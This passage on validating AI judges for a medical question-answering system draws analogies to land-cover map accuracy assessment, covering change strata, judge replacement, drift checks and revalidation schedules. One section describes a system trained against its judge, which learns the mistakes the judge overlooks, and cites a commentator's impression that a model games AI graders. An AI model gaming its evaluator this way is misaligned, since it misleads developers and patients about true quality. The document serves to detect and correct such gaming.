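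Areas of change need extra points because they are usually small. Suppose a region has a million pixels and a random sample of 1,000 points, so each point represents 1,000 pixels. A new map shows change on 5,000 pixels, which contain only about five points. The mapmakers make these pixels a separate stratum and add 100 points, so each of the 105 points there now represents about 48 pixels. If 80 of those 105 points really changed and no points elsewhere did, the estimated change is 0.38% of the region. Without new weights, the estimate would be 80 out of 1,100, or 7.3%. In the Copernicus design, the added points are temporary, which keeps the strata simple at the next update.

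Comparing the old map with the new one is not an adequate shortcut. If two forest maps are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, 9.5% of the pixels will appear to change even if no forest has changed.

Rechecking every old label is expensive, so the mapmakers divide the work:

1. An algorithm searches the satellite record for sample points where the land has probably changed, and interpreters revisit those points.
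2. They also revisit a random selection of the other points, to find out whether the algorithm misses changes.
3. After about five years, they revisit all of them.

Some maps change continuously. A system that issues alerts about illegal logging may add or withdraw alerts after each satellite pass, so its accuracy on one day may not be typical. The protocol advises assessing all the alerts from a longer period, such as a year, and reporting how late they came and how many were right. A judge that monitors live conversations for misbehaviour should be assessed the same way, especially if the developer often updates the monitored system.

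An AI evaluator can adapt the change stratum too. Suppose a new version of the medical system answers the same 2,000 questions, and the judge's verdict changes on 240 of them. Clinicians should mark a large share of these 240, but they should also mark a random sample of the other 1,760. If the new version gained or lost a right answer on even 3% of the 1,760, the judge missed about 53 changes.

The clinicians' old marks do not apply to the new version's reworded answers, unlike the labels of most forest points, which can be reused. The old marks are still useful for testing judges.

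### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. In the trusted sample of 400 answers, the original judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. If a newer judge passes 228 of the 240 right answers and rejects 80 of the 160 wrong ones, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 50%. The system's expected raw score then rises from 70% to 77%, although its true accuracy is still 60%. J falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so the newer judge is also slightly worse at separating two systems.

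Real judges differ by more than this. In *MeditronFO*, the team's Apertus-70B model won 41.4% of its comparisons with MedGemma when Gemma-4-31B was the judge, but only 28.9% when Qwen3.8-27B was. Favouritism does not explain the gap, since the Gemma judge was harsher on MedGemma, its own relative, than the Qwen judge was. A developer who switched from the Gemma judge to the Qwen judge between two reports would show a fall of more than 12 percentage points without any change in the models.

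The evaluator can test a new judge without any more clinician time by running it on the answers that clinicians have already marked and calculating its sensitivity and specificity. This works only if those answers still resemble the ones in the test and the new judge was not trained on the marks.

A provider can replace the model behind a commercial service without notice, so the evaluator may not know that the judge has changed. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They fitted it to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that it could detect a change of model behind such a service.

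A simpler check is to send the judge the same 300 control answers every week. If reruns of an unchanged judge normally alter 2% of its verdicts, the evaluator should expect about six changed verdicts. Twelve or more would occur by chance only about one time in fifty, so a count that high would be a good reason to investigate.

### Newer judges are not always better

Evidence from a difficult judging task gives little support for assuming that each new judge will be at least as good as the last. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

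Reliable labels were hard to obtain. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, and four researchers scored each group of three. At first, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues found 68% agreement among the revised judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. The final benchmark has 92 pairs and includes only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

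Like the unanimous pairs in AutoMOOVE, these should be the easier cases, yet most models did no better than guessing. Some models' estimated preferences moved by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals changed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. The figure is rough with so few pairs, but it suggests that changing a judge's prompt can matter as much as changing the model.

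Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Anthropic's Opus 5. All of them scored lower than Fable 5 and within the range expected from guessing.

The benchmark is too small to show that the newer models are worse. A judge that guessed on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40 and 60%, and these pairs are not fully independent because some proposals appear in up to ten of them. The labels are also open to question, because each researcher had only 150 minutes for 15 proposals, and more time might have changed some of the preferences. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong raised this time limit and also objected that Fable 5 used little reasoning and had no web search. Even so, an evaluator who replaces Fable 5 with a newer model has no grounds for assuming that it will judge proposals better.

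### Systems trained against the judge

An AI system can change in response to the judge that evaluates it, unlike a forest, which does not change in response to the algorithm that maps it. Developers often use a judge's verdicts to train a system or to choose between versions of it. The system's score can then rise because its answers are better or because the judge is more likely to pass its wrong answers.

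Suppose a developer trains the medical system to produce answers that the judge passes. The judge's pass rate rises from 70% to 85%, but the share of answers that clinicians would accept rises only from 60% to 62%. Of every 100 answers, the judge now passes about 59 that are right (95% of the 62) and 26 that are wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 62% |
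| Judge's pass rate | 70% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 60% | 31% |
| J | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Score corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 90% |

The judge is the same model as before, but its specificity fell because the system learned to make the kinds of mistake that the judge overlooks. The old correction makes the estimate worse because it treats the extra passes as better answers. A correction borrowed from another system can also make the estimate worse.

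Scores can rise for reasons other than better medical content, even when nobody trains on the judge's verdicts. The training in *MeditronFO* raised Apertus-70B's HealthBench score by 9.9 points, but it also made the answers longer. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points. Longer answers may be more complete, so the difference may not all be error, but it shows how much of a gain can depend on length.

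Recent models show signs of the problem, but there are no good measurements of it yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Astra seems skilled at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one user's impression rather than a test result.

Training towards a benchmark can also bring real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that raised a model's scores on safety benchmarks. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used and in simulated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to both. Without these tests, they could not have known whether the model was behaving more safely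 or had only become better at the original benchmarks.

A developer can reduce the risk by using one judge for training and another, from a different company, for the final score. This only partly helps, because judges from different companies share many errors. A fresh sample marked by clinicians is more reliable, since the system could not have learned from those marks.

Keeping some marked answers private also helps, but it conflicts with practice in land-cover mapping, where Tyukavina and colleagues want reference data to be public so that others can check them. *TASTE* releases its data only to AI safety researchers, on request. An evaluator could publish the method and the counts immediately, give the answers only to an outside auditor at first, and publish them once they are no longer in use.

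### When to validate again

The amount of work depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New judge, prompt or settings | Run the judge on answers that clinicians have already marked |
| Unusually many changed verdicts on the control answers | The same, as if the judge were new |
| New system, or a new version of one | Have clinicians mark a random sample of its answers |
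| Training or selection with the judge's verdicts | The same, and discard the old correction |
| New kinds of question | Add a stratum for them and mark a random sample from it |
| Revised medical guidance | Review the marks it affects, plus a random selection of the others |
| None of these for a year | Review a random selection of the marks |

The one-year limit is a matter of judgement. Five years between full reviews may be reasonable for land-cover labels, but medical guidance can change within months.

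A new system's score is at stage 1 at best until the evaluator has marked that system's answers, because the evidence about the judge comes from other systems. A small sample is often enough to find a serious problem. For the system trained against the judge, 130 random answers would include about 50 wrong ones, and the judge would reject only about 15 of them instead of the 30 expected from its old specificity, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At the earlier rate, marking the 130 answers would take the clinicians about 28 hours. But a small sample that shows no problem does not justify keeping the old correction, because it could easily miss a drop of a few points.
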